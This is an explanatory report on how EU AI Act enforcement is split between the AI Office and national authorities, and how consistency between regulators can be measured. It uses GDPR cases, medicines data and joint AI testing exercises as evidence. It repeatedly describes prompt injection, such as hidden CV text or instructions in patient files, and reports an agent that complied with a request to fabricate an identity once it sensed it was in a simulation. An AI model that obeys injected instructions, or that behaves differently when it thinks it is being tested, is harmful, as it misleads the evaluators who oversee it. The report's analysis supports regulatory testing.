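# Consistent judgments about AI risk across national enforcement authorities

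## Who enforces AI rules in the European Union

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in all 27 member states. National authorities enforce most of it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rest. An example with one AI model that reaches the public by three routes shows the split. Suppose a company trains a large model and offers it as its own chatbot. Another firm pays for access to the model and builds a recruitment tool on it that ranks job applications. The first company also puts the model into its own medical device, which reads patient files and suggests diagnoses.

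The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models and some AI systems, assesses the chatbot. National authorities assess the recruitment tool because a different firm sells it. They also assess the medical device, even though one company made both the model and the device, because the law leaves AI in regulated products to national bodies. If the model follows instructions hidden in the text it processes, a web page can hijack the chatbot, an applicant can climb the ranking with a line of white text in a CV, and a stray sentence in a patient file can alter a diagnosis. Three regulators may have to examine this same flaw, or more if the tool and the device are sold in several countries, and they may reach different conclusions.

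### What the Act regulates

The Act treats AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament research note, describes an AI system as machine-based, working with some autonomy and generating outputs from the inputs it receives. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and firms can build it into many systems. The example has one model and three systems. The rules on models bind the company that trained the model. If the model poses "systemic risk", such as a threat to democratic processes or public security, the company must also evaluate the model and assess those risks.

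The rules for AI systems depend mostly on how the system is used. Most uses carry few or no duties. Some require transparency, such as making clear to people that they are talking to a chatbot and not a person. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to fill a recognition database.

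High-risk AI systems, which the Act subjects to strict checks, fall between these. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside check. A system with an Annex III use is exempt if its provider, the firm that develops it and puts it on the market, concludes that it poses no significant risk. The provider must write down that assessment before the sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

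Checks take place before and after sale. Before sale, some systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to certify products. The certificate is valid across the EU. A separate national body, the notifying authority, chooses and monitors the notified bodies. The medical device in the example would normally need a certificate. The recruitment tool would not, and its provider would check the tool's compliance itself, because outside certification covers only regulated products and some biometric systems (those that identify or categorise people by their bodies).

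Once an AI system is on the market, the national market surveillance authority takes over. It checks systems and can restrict or withdraw them or impose fines. According to the European Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authority can access a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to it. It must also report the measures it takes and the results of its risk evaluations to the Commission and the other member states.

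### The bodies at EU level

The AI Office has sole charge of the rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office is its secretariat. The Board advises on and coordinates the application of the Act, and national market surveillance authorities cooperate through it. The European Commission lists ten Board meetings up to 18 November 2026. The Board cannot overrule a national authority, but the Commission can decide whether a contested national measure was justified under a separate safeguard procedure.

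The other two bodies only advise. The Commission selects independent experts for the Scientific Panel, which helps the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. The Advisory Forum brings together industry, start-ups, civil society and academia to provide technical expertise to the Board and the Commission.

The EU's own institutions have a supervisor to themselves, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which acts as their market surveillance authority.

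### Article 75: who gets which case

Article 75 of the Act divides responsibility between the AI Office and the national authorities. It originally put a system under the AI Office if the same provider had made both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this division with effect from 27 July 2026. The AI Office is now exclusively competent for systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in the same corporate group, and for systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission gives this status to the services with the biggest audiences.

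The first case has four exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III);
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, the last where the system serves their financial business;
- systems for the administration of justice.

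Recruitment is not on that list, so who judges the recruitment tool depends, oddly, on who sells it. The AI Office would judge the tool if the company that trained the model also sold it, but an outside firm sells it, so national authorities judge it instead.

The exceptions apply only to the first case. On a plain reading, the AI Office is responsible for any system inside a very large platform, whatever the system does. This second case already matters because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

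The AI Office has exclusive competence over the chatbot's provider. This extends to a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same group. Other deployers, such as a school or an employer, answer to their national authority. A complaint about the chatbot's effect on a job applicant could therefore go to the AI Office, a national authority, or both, depending on whose conduct is at issue.

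The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. The Omnibus specifies some of these powers, including inspecting premises, making a company's commitments binding, and imposing daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. If one of these systems needs outside certification, the Commission arranges for notified bodies to assess it. Before the AI Office bans, restricts or recalls a system in a country, it must notify that country's authority.

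National authorities can also ask the AI Office to act. If one of them has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach involving a system that the AI Office supervises, it can send a reasoned request that names the provider or deployer, describes the facts and identifies the provisions at stake. The AI Office must reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. It must take "utmost account" of the request but is free to refuse. The Omnibus sets no deadline for any investigation that follows. In the meantime, the national authority can do little about the provider, because the AI Office's competence is exclusive.

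### When the rules apply

The Act comes into application in stages, and the Omnibus moved several of them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on enforcement bodies; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including openness duties for chatbots; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
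| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; duty to mark AI-generated content for generators on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products in Annex I, such as medical devices |

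The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities were all late. They also wrote in the Omnibus that timely guidance and standards matter for reducing the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states.

No authority, then, can find the recruitment tool in breach of the high-risk rules before December 2027, or the medical device before August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as at least one unit was lawfully sold before that date. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Two nearly identical recruitment tools, one launched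 in November 2027 and the other in January 2028, could therefore be treated differently even if authorities agree.

Until those dates, there will be no case law on high-risk systems. Evidence has to come from older fields of regulation, chiefly competition, telecoms and medicines, on how national authorities come to disagree about the same case and what leads them to agree.

### How far the member states have got

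Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of progress one week before the deadline, found most member states behind schedule. Each country also needs a single point of contact to deal with the AI Office and other countries' authorities, according to the *Single Point of Contact* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. In March 2026, Marcelin found contact points for eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list. In an April copy of that list, three of the eight were still marked as awaiting a national decision.

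The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, keeps a fuller count in a public tracker. On 17 June 2026, it found that nine member states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Twelve more had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had named nobody. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. That should make ten by the Institute's criteria.

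These counts are uncertain, though. The Institute includes Denmark among the nine because a law in force since August 2025 names the Agency for Digital Government. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report of 6 August, said the country had still not named a national supervisor. Perhaps the law covers only part of the Act. Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain were on the Commission's list in April, but the Institute still regarded their arrangements as incomplete two months later.

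The countries have also organised enforcement very differently. In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications is the notifying authority, market surveillance authority and contact point. Hungary gave market surveillance to a government minister, and Italy gave it mainly to its cybersecurity agency. Spain set up a new agency for AI. Luxembourg's bill relies on the data protection commission. Ireland spread the work most widely, and Euronews (2025) reported its announcement of some 15 authorities as a sign that the country was ready. A complaint about the recruitment tool could therefore go first to telecoms officials in one country and to cybersecurity or privacy officials in another.

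*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps enforcement in 30 countries (the member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) as of 1 September. Two thirds spread enforcement across existing sector regulators, about 27% concentrated it in one main body, and the rest had not settled on a model. Some of these classifications are debatable. The Netherlands is classed as centralised, for example, but the Future of Life Institute describes a Dutch draft law with ten sectoral authorities.

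Cabas Arráiz found 41 market surveillance authorities. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, from the law firm CMS, counts every regulator that polices a type of product that might contain AI, including the Hellenic Recycling Agency in Greece and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Many of these bodies may never see an AI case. For medical devices, however, the larger count is closer to the truth. The European Commission's *List of national market surveillance authorities by sector* has two bodies for Austria alone, and its Belgian entries include the nuclear control agency.

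AI rules differ less across the European Union than the bodies that enforce them. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and finds that more than half of them apply the AI Act. In Schrepel's view, enforcement is now a greater challenge to the single market than national rules are.

### Three kinds of verdict

A verdict here means an authority's conclusion on a case. Authorities can differ over three kinds of verdict, one of which concerns risk. The recruitment tool's provider might claim that the tool only tidies up applications before a human reads them, and an authority has to accept or reject that claim. The Commission has to decide whether a model poses systemic risk.

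Another kind concerns test results, for example whether the tool resists instructions hidden in a CV, and how often it may fail before an authority calls it unsafe.

The third concerns serious incidents, which providers of high-risk systems will have to report, normally to a national authority. For systems under Article 75, the report goes to the AI Office, which passes it to the authority in the provider's home country. If a patient comes to harm after the medical device suggests a wrong diagnosis, someone has to decide whether the event counts as a serious incident, whether the device caused it, and whether the device can stay on sale.

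## What it means for authorities to be consistent, and how to measure it

Authorities are consistent when similar cases get similar verdicts, whichever authority decides. If the Polish and Portuguese authorities examine the same version of the recruitment tool, and Poland restricts it while Portugal leaves it on sale, they are inconsistent. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, under which consistent regulators also work the same way, act at the same time and get the answer right.

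Two authorities can follow the same checklist and still disagree about a CV-screening tool, because each inspector has to decide how many successful attacks make it unsafe. They can also use different methods and agree. Poland's authority might attack the tool in a laboratory while Portugal's reads the provider's own test logs, and both might conclude that hidden text in a CV moves an applicant up the list. A common procedure probably makes agreement more likely, but regulators should check whether authorities reach the same conclusions rather than assume it because they use the same forms.

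Speed is also separate from consistency. If Portugal restricts the tool in March and Poland does so in September, their verdicts match, but applicants in Poland faced a faulty tool for six more months. That delay is a harm worth measuring separately. In practice, delay and disagreement are easy to confuse, because in June observers can't tell whether Poland disagrees or is just slow.

Correctness is the most important thing the definition leaves out. Imagine that all 27 authorities test the medical device on the same 500 patient files. Each file contains a stray instruction in English. The manufacturer has trained the device to ignore such instructions, and it passes. It still obeys the same instructions in Greek or Hungarian, which nobody has tried. All 27 authorities clear a dangerous device, and their consistency is perfect. (Had they used different tests, one of them might have caught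 the flaw.)

Examples like this involve two kinds of error. Suppose the device really obeys stray instructions in 20% of files. If five authorities measure 14%, 18%, 20%, 23% and 25%, their errors scatter around the truth, and their average is still 20%. Some scatter is unavoidable because every test uses only a sample of possible inputs. If all five use the English files and measure about 1%, they share an error that averaging can't remove. Comparing the authorities' results reveals scatter but not an error they all make. Detecting a shared error requires giving them a case with a known answer, such as a device in which testers have planted a flaw.

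No authority has yet ruled on a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the closest cases come from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies throughout the EU, and national authorities enforce it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has blocked at least three AI chatbots: Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Many of its counterparts also examined ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but most did not block them.

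### ChatGPT in 2023

OpenAI's ChatGPT had a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later, the Garante, acting on press reports, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, according to the Court of Rome's judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

Reuters, in a story that ThePrint carried, reported that the French and Irish regulators had asked the Garante for the basis of its ban and that Germany's commissioner said Germany could follow. Sweden's regulator had no plan for a ban, and Spain's had received no complaint. The authority in the German state of Hesse shared the Garante's concerns but warned against "hasty assessments", according to Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023). Ireland's commissioner, Helen Dixon, wanted to understand the technology better before regulators rushed into prohibitions that "really aren't going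 to stand up", Reuters (2023) reported.

The authorities differed mainly in their tolerance of risk. Italy stopped the service first and investigated afterwards, while Hesse had the same worries but wanted to investigate first. The law hardly differed, and neither did the facts, since every authority was looking at the same service and the same widely reported breach. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU at the time, so there was no lead authority to handle the cross-border case on behalf of the others, and each country could act on its own territory. Spain's authority had not looked at the case in early April, so it had no verdict and should not be counted as disagreeing with Italy.

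The ban was short. The Garante suspended it on 11 April and set conditions. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way for people to opt out of having their data used for training, and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The European Data Protection Board, the committee of national data protection authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT that April. The task force's May 2024 report contained only preliminary views.

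Meanwhile, in February 2024, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment, which made Ireland the lead authority. The Garante referred the violations it considered ongoing to Ireland and kept those it considered finished. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for the violations it had kept, including failing to report the data breach, training its models without a proper legal basis and lacking age checks.

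On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The court held that any case still open when a company gains an EU establishment passes to the lead authority. It found no legal basis for the Garante's distinction between finished and continuing breaches, which would make which authority decides depend on the merits of the case. The court also noted that other authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

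So the ruling doesn't show that either Italy or the authorities that waited were right. Dixon's prediction was at most half true, because the ruling overturned the fine, not the ban, which had ended nearly three years earlier. The fine was overturned on the question of who could impose it.

Lawyers disagree about whether Ireland will decide the merits. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects it to. AI-Regulation's *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, because the conduct came before OpenAI was established in Ireland. If that is right, no authority may be able to punish the conduct. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum noted that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. A measure that compares only final decisions in force would have found no disagreement among the authorities,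 because there were no such decisions.

### DeepSeek in 2025

The second case moved faster. On 28 January 2025 the Garante sent questions to the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante found that the website still worked for people who had already registered. On 30 January it prohibited the companies from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), finds several breaches, including a privacy policy available only in English, the lack of an EU representative and the storage of data in China.

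Most other authorities asked questions. Ireland and Croatia requested information, France and Poland began analysing the service, Greece opened an investigation, and Lithuania advised citizens to be careful (Christakis and Raj 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*). DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, so there was again no lead authority.

Germany took five months to reach a similar conclusion. In May the Berlin authority asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to review such notices but lets them decide what to do. In January 2026 Christakis and Raj found the app still in the German stores and the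 Italian ban still in force.

Italy's Garante and the Berlin authority agreed that DeepSeek was breaking the law and that its users' data should not be in China, but they relied on different articles. The Garante treated storage in China as a breach of the duty to keep data secure. Berlin treated it as an unlawful transfer to a third country, which Christakis and Raj think was probably the wrong ground. They cite European Data Protection Board guidelines, under which a foreign company that collects data directly from its users is not making a transfer. If they are right, a court could uphold one verdict and strike down the other, even though the two authorities agree about the service.

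DeepSeek had also changed. It published a privacy policy with a section for Europe in February and named an EU representative in late May, so Berlin was judging a somewhat more compliant company than the Garante had judged in January. But these changes explain little of the early gap. In the first weeks, Lithuania and Italy assessed much the same service, and Lithuania issued a warning while Italy issued a ban. That looks like a difference in risk tolerance, or perhaps in how much evidence each authority wants before it acts.

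South Korea's regulator acted differently, under its own law. DeepSeek withdrew its app there in February 2025 at the regulator's request, accepted a list of corrections and returned on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute the better cooperation partly to the regulator's record of tough enforcement.

### When a difference is justified

When two authorities reach different verdicts, one way to judge the difference is to imagine that they swap files. The difference is justified if each would reach the other's verdict, because it comes from the cases. If each would stick to its own verdict, the difference comes from the authorities and needs an explanation.

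Differences in facts usually pass this check. An authority has no reason to restrict a medical device that nobody sells in its country. A device that follows hidden instructions in Greek but not in Danish may deserve different verdicts in Greece and Denmark, at least until the manufacturer fixes it. A difference in evidence also passes, but only while it lasts. An authority that decides in January knows less than one that decides in June, and it should read the later authority's file once that file exists.

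The law sometimes allows authorities to diverge. Article 66 of the GDPR, for example, lets an authority take provisional measures on its own territory when it sees an urgent need to protect people, so one country may act before the others for a while.

Differences in workload are an understandable reason for inconsistent judgments, but they are hard to defend because knowing that the local inspectors were busy doesn't help a patient. Whether differences in risk tolerance are defensible depends on the law. If the law sets one threshold for the whole EU, an authority that applies a looser one is misapplying the law. But if the law leaves the judgment open, as it largely does for urgent measures, two careful authorities can disagree without either being at fault.

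On this reasoning, the few weeks in 2023 when ChatGPT was available in Sweden but not in Italy were defensible. The authorities had had little time to examine the service, the measure was provisional, and the Garante lifted it. The DeepSeek case is worse. A year after the Italian ban, the authorities had had ample time to compare files, yet the app was still available in Germany under the same regulation. Part of that gap comes from the tools the authorities chose. Berlin also found the service unlawful, but it notified the app stores, whereas the Garante issued an order to the company. A comparison of authorities therefore has to examine what each one found separately from what happened as a result.

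### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Measuring how often authorities disagree requires a set of cases. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two authorities reach the same verdict. If Poland and Portugal each examined the same 100 AI systems and either flagged each one as unsafe or cleared it, their percent agreement would be the share of those systems on which their verdicts matched.

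| | Portugal flags | Portugal clears |
|---|---|---|
| **Poland flags** | 10 | 5 |
| **Poland clears** | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 systems out of 100, so agreement is 90%. The figure is flattering, because both authorities clear most systems and would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, removes the agreement that one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

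Each authority flags 15% of the systems. If they picked those systems at random, both would flag a given system 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and both would clear it 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so they would agree by chance 74.5% of the time. That makes κ (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and those above 0.80 as almost perfect.

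The correction for chance agreement matters most when unsafe systems are rare. If two authorities each flag ten of 1,000 systems, and only two systems are on both lists, the authorities agree on 98.4% of the systems, but κ is 0.19.

If the authorities keep records only of systems that at least one of them flagged, the 80 that both cleared drop out and 20 remain. The two authorities agree on ten of these, so agreement is 50%. Each flagged 15 of the 20, so chance agreement is 62.5% and κ is (0.50 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about −0.33. κ has dropped from "substantial" to worse than chance, although neither authority has changed any of its judgments.

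This is partly an artefact, because κ cannot rise above zero when there are no systems that both authorities cleared. Even if both had flagged 18 of the 20 systems and each had flagged one more alone, agreement would be 90% and κ about −0.05. When the pool contains only systems that at least one authority flagged, each authority flags nearly everything in it, so the formula attributes almost all of their agreement to chance.

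κ also cannot tell scatter from a difference in strictness. In the table, each authority flags five systems that the other clears, which looks like scatter. Suppose instead that Poland flags all ten of Portugal's systems and ten more. Agreement is still 90% and κ is 0.62, almost the same as before, but now one authority is simply stricter than the other. That pattern is visible in the four counts and invisible in κ.

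### Warning letters from four medicines agencies

Real numbers of this kind exist for medicines regulation. When a new risk emerges in a medicine already on sale, the regulator can agree with the manufacturer on a warning letter to doctors or, in serious cases, withdraw the medicine. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* (Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2014) compared how national agencies used these powers.

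Researchers started with the ten EU countries with the highest drug sales and kept the four whose agencies had put their safety letters online since 2001: France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, then a member state. They searched the four agencies' websites for safety letters and withdrawals up to April 2013, covering 185 new medicines that the European Medicines Agency had approved between 2001 and 2010. They found 95 communications (90 letters and five withdrawals) about 53 medicines. All four agencies had issued 20 of the 95, and 16 came from one agency alone.

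Zeitoun and colleagues then calculated agreement for each pair of agencies in two ways. They compared whether the agencies had issued any communication about each of the 185 medicines, and they compared the agencies on each of the 95 communications.

| Pair | Agreement, 185 medicines | κ | Agreement, 95 communications | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Netherlands | 95.7% | 0.89 | 72.6% | 0.27 |
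| France and UK | 95.1% | 0.87 | 72.6% | 0.17 |
| Netherlands and UK | 95.1% | 0.87 | 68.4% | 0.24 |
| Netherlands and Spain | 85.2% | 0.50 | 60.6% | 0.09 |
| UK and Spain | 84.1% | 0.47 | 37.9% | −0.01 |
| France and Spain | 83.1% | 0.47 | 33.0% | −0.12 |

The same four agencies, over the same years, show moderate to almost perfect agreement in one column and agreement hardly better than chance in the other. The columns differ in two ways.

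The first is the unit of comparison. Two agencies that warn about different side effects of the same medicine agree if the unit is the medicine and disagree if it is the warning letter. For efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, France alone sent a letter about nerve damage, three countries sent one about a rare brain infection, and all four later withdrew the drug. In the AI case, one authority might flag the recruitment tool because it obeys hidden text and another because it ranks women lower. A register of flagged tools would show the two in agreement.

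The pool of cases changed too. No agency issued anything about 132 of the 185 medicines, and each of these counts as agreement for every pair. The 95 communications include only matters on which at least one agency acted. France and the Netherlands agreed on 69 of them and had both issued 60, which leaves about nine that neither issued. With so few such cases, κ was bound to be low. Zeitoun and colleagues read the low values as slight to fair agreement. That seems harsh for France and the Netherlands, which agreed on nearly three in four communications, but the 33% agreement between France and Spain is poor whatever the formula.

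Much of the disagreement involves Spain, whose agency issued communications about 21 medicines, against 44 to 50 for each of the others. Zeitoun and colleagues suggest that some agencies may have been overwhelmed, or may have believed that too many letters would lead doctors to stop paying attention, but they tested neither explanation. They also searched only websites, so they counted a letter that an agency sent but never posted as missing. Spain may therefore have differed more in what it published than in what it decided. They counted a pair of agencies as agreeing when one had acted and the medicine was not on sale in the other's country, which is the right way to treat a justified difference.

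Timing was a smaller problem. Among the 79 communications that at least two agencies issued, the median gap between the first and the last was 13 days. The French agency was usually late, and the British agency was first on 52 of the 63 communications they both issued. Some of the four agencies never posted some warnings on their websites, whereas a difference in speed alone would have made doctors wait a couple of weeks.

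### What an AI regulator should record

The medicines data don't show why an agency has no letter on its website. The agency may have studied the risk and decided against a warning, or it may never have considered the risk, just as Spain's data protection authority had not yet received a complaint about ChatGPT. A study based on public notices cannot distinguish these cases, and κ counts both the same way.

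Market surveillance authorities can avoid this problem if they start recording every system they examine, including those they clear, before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. They would also have to mark all other systems as unexamined or not on sale in their country. Each entry needs the exact version of the system, the date, the evidence and the reason for the verdict, because without these nobody can tell whether a difference between verdicts is justified. Each finding should have its own entry, so that hidden text and biased ranking are not recorded as a single problem. Entries should also record the finding separately from the measure that followed, or Berlin and Rome will appear to have disagreed about DeepSeek more than they did.

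If the authorities mostly report evaluations that end badly to the Commission, anyone comparing the authorities in 2029 will have data on only the 20 flagged systems, not all 100. Publishing the four counts for each pair of authorities would be better than publishing either percentage, since readers could then calculate whichever measure they trust and see which authority is stricter.

Even complete records would not reveal the error made by the 27 authorities with the English-only test. If all of them cleared every device, agreement would be 100%, and κ would be undefined, because chance agreement would also be 100% and the formula would divide by zero. The error would be found only if someone reviewed the old clearances after a patient was harmed and marked which were wrong.

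## Why two authorities can test the same AI model and disagree

Suppose the Polish and Portuguese authorities both test whether the recruitment tool obeys instructions hidden in a CV. Poland fails it and Portugal passes it, though both inspectors worked carefully. The difference could have arisen at almost any step, from the copy of the model each inspector loaded to the words in the Act against which each judged the result.

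The best evidence on why authorities disagree comes from government laboratories that were trying to get the same answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links government bodies that test AI and has run three joint exercises. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) covers the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers safety rules in ten languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools.

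| Exercise | Models | Languages | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | English, plus one test in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Languages, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia |
| Agents, 2025 | Two unnamed models | 9 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |

Three members of the network, including the EU's AI Office, ran the tests in the agent exercise's cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The network cared more about method than scores, and the models are now old. The record is still useful because it shows how competent testers got different numbers, even in the pilot, where they met every week.

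### Which copy of the model

Two reports on the same model can describe tests of different setups. Anyone can download Llama-3.1 405B, but the institutes still had to choose which version to load, whether to compress it to run on cheaper machines, whose cloud to use, how much randomness to allow, and how long an answer could be. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists all of these among the small differences that can change a result.

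Some differences in test settings matter less than expected. South Korea's institute tested one model at eleven levels of randomness, five times at each level, and found no significant difference in how the agent behaved.

Closed products are harder to test consistently because the company behind the chatbot can change the model, or the filters around it, overnight. The recruitment tool's provider may not notice a change, because it rents its model from another firm. If Poland tests the tool in March and Portugal in April, they could be testing different software with the same name and version number.

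Authorities can also disagree because they have different access to the model. An inspector who questions the chatbot through its public website tests the model and its filters together, while one with direct access to the model may find that it readily writes what the filters would have stopped. Both findings are true, but they describe different systems. The obvious fix is for authorities to test the same frozen copy, or to run the test once in a shared laboratory, such as the testing support structures that the Act provides for.

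### Prompts and languages

If Poland hides its instructions in Polish and Portugal hides them in Portuguese, they are running different tests. In the pilot, Llama did better in English than in any other language, and far better than in Yoruba or Swahili. Part of that gap may come from how the model was tested, since the American team gave it worked examples in English whatever the language of the question.

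The effect of language looks smaller and less consistent for safety rules. Vij and colleagues found that safeguards in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results for both models. Protections against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its rules) were the weakest. In the agent exercise, agents behaved safely in about 40% of English tasks, slightly better than in the other languages combined, but Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they split the results by model and type of risk. Between them, the two exercises covered only two of the EU's 24 official languages, English and French, so neither tested Polish or Portuguese.

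Translation adds errors of its own. The agent exercise needed about 1,200 translated tasks and 1,000 translated software tools, and sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. The agent then looked for a person who did not exist in the tool's data, and the test failed for a reason unrelated to safety. Literal translation can also leave English names in a Japanese prompt, which makes the prompt a worse test of Japanese.

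The test environment can also lead authorities to different conclusions. The agent exercise used simulated tools, and some behaved differently from the real ones. For example, a mock search tool for the code site GitHub rejected search commands that GitHub accepts. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. When testers told one to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, the agent complied and added a warning about using "such simulations responsibly". Inspectors could disagree about whether it would have refused in real life, and the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence to settle the question.

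Real surroundings vary as much as simulated ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic, an AI company, had its model Claude run a vending machine. The second attempt used better models and oversight tools, and it went much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An authority that had watched the system only in Anthropic's offices would have passed it.

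### How hard the testers try

Models score higher when testers give them more help. In the pilot, the three institutes ran Llama on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one, on a measure that combines the share of right answers it found with the share of its answers that were right. If the pass mark had been 80, the model would have passed only the American test.

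Newer models' scores differ more between test setups. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, according to the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

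The setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes this difference for an earlier model in the same family. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one.

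The reasoning effort that testers select also matters, but only on the standard setup. There, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. On the adapted setup, it scored 98.0% at low effort and 98.6% at maximum effort.

OpenAI had argued in July that the standard setup understated its models' abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) refers to the two settings just described, retained reasoning and condensed histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% without them because the official setup discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a single setup without any company's special features keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes both scores, which seems right, since they measure different things.

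The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, as Faisal reported, well ahead of Astra. On the results page, which shows Astra's adapted score, Fable has 97.72% and Astra 100%. Two authorities comparing the two models' capabilities could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each supported by published scores.

Authorities can decide which setup to use before they start testing. Employers get the recruitment tool in one setup, so inspectors should test that one. A general-purpose model goes to thousands of developers, some of whom will build better setups than any inspector has time to build, so testing it in the strongest available setup is a safer way to judge what it can do.

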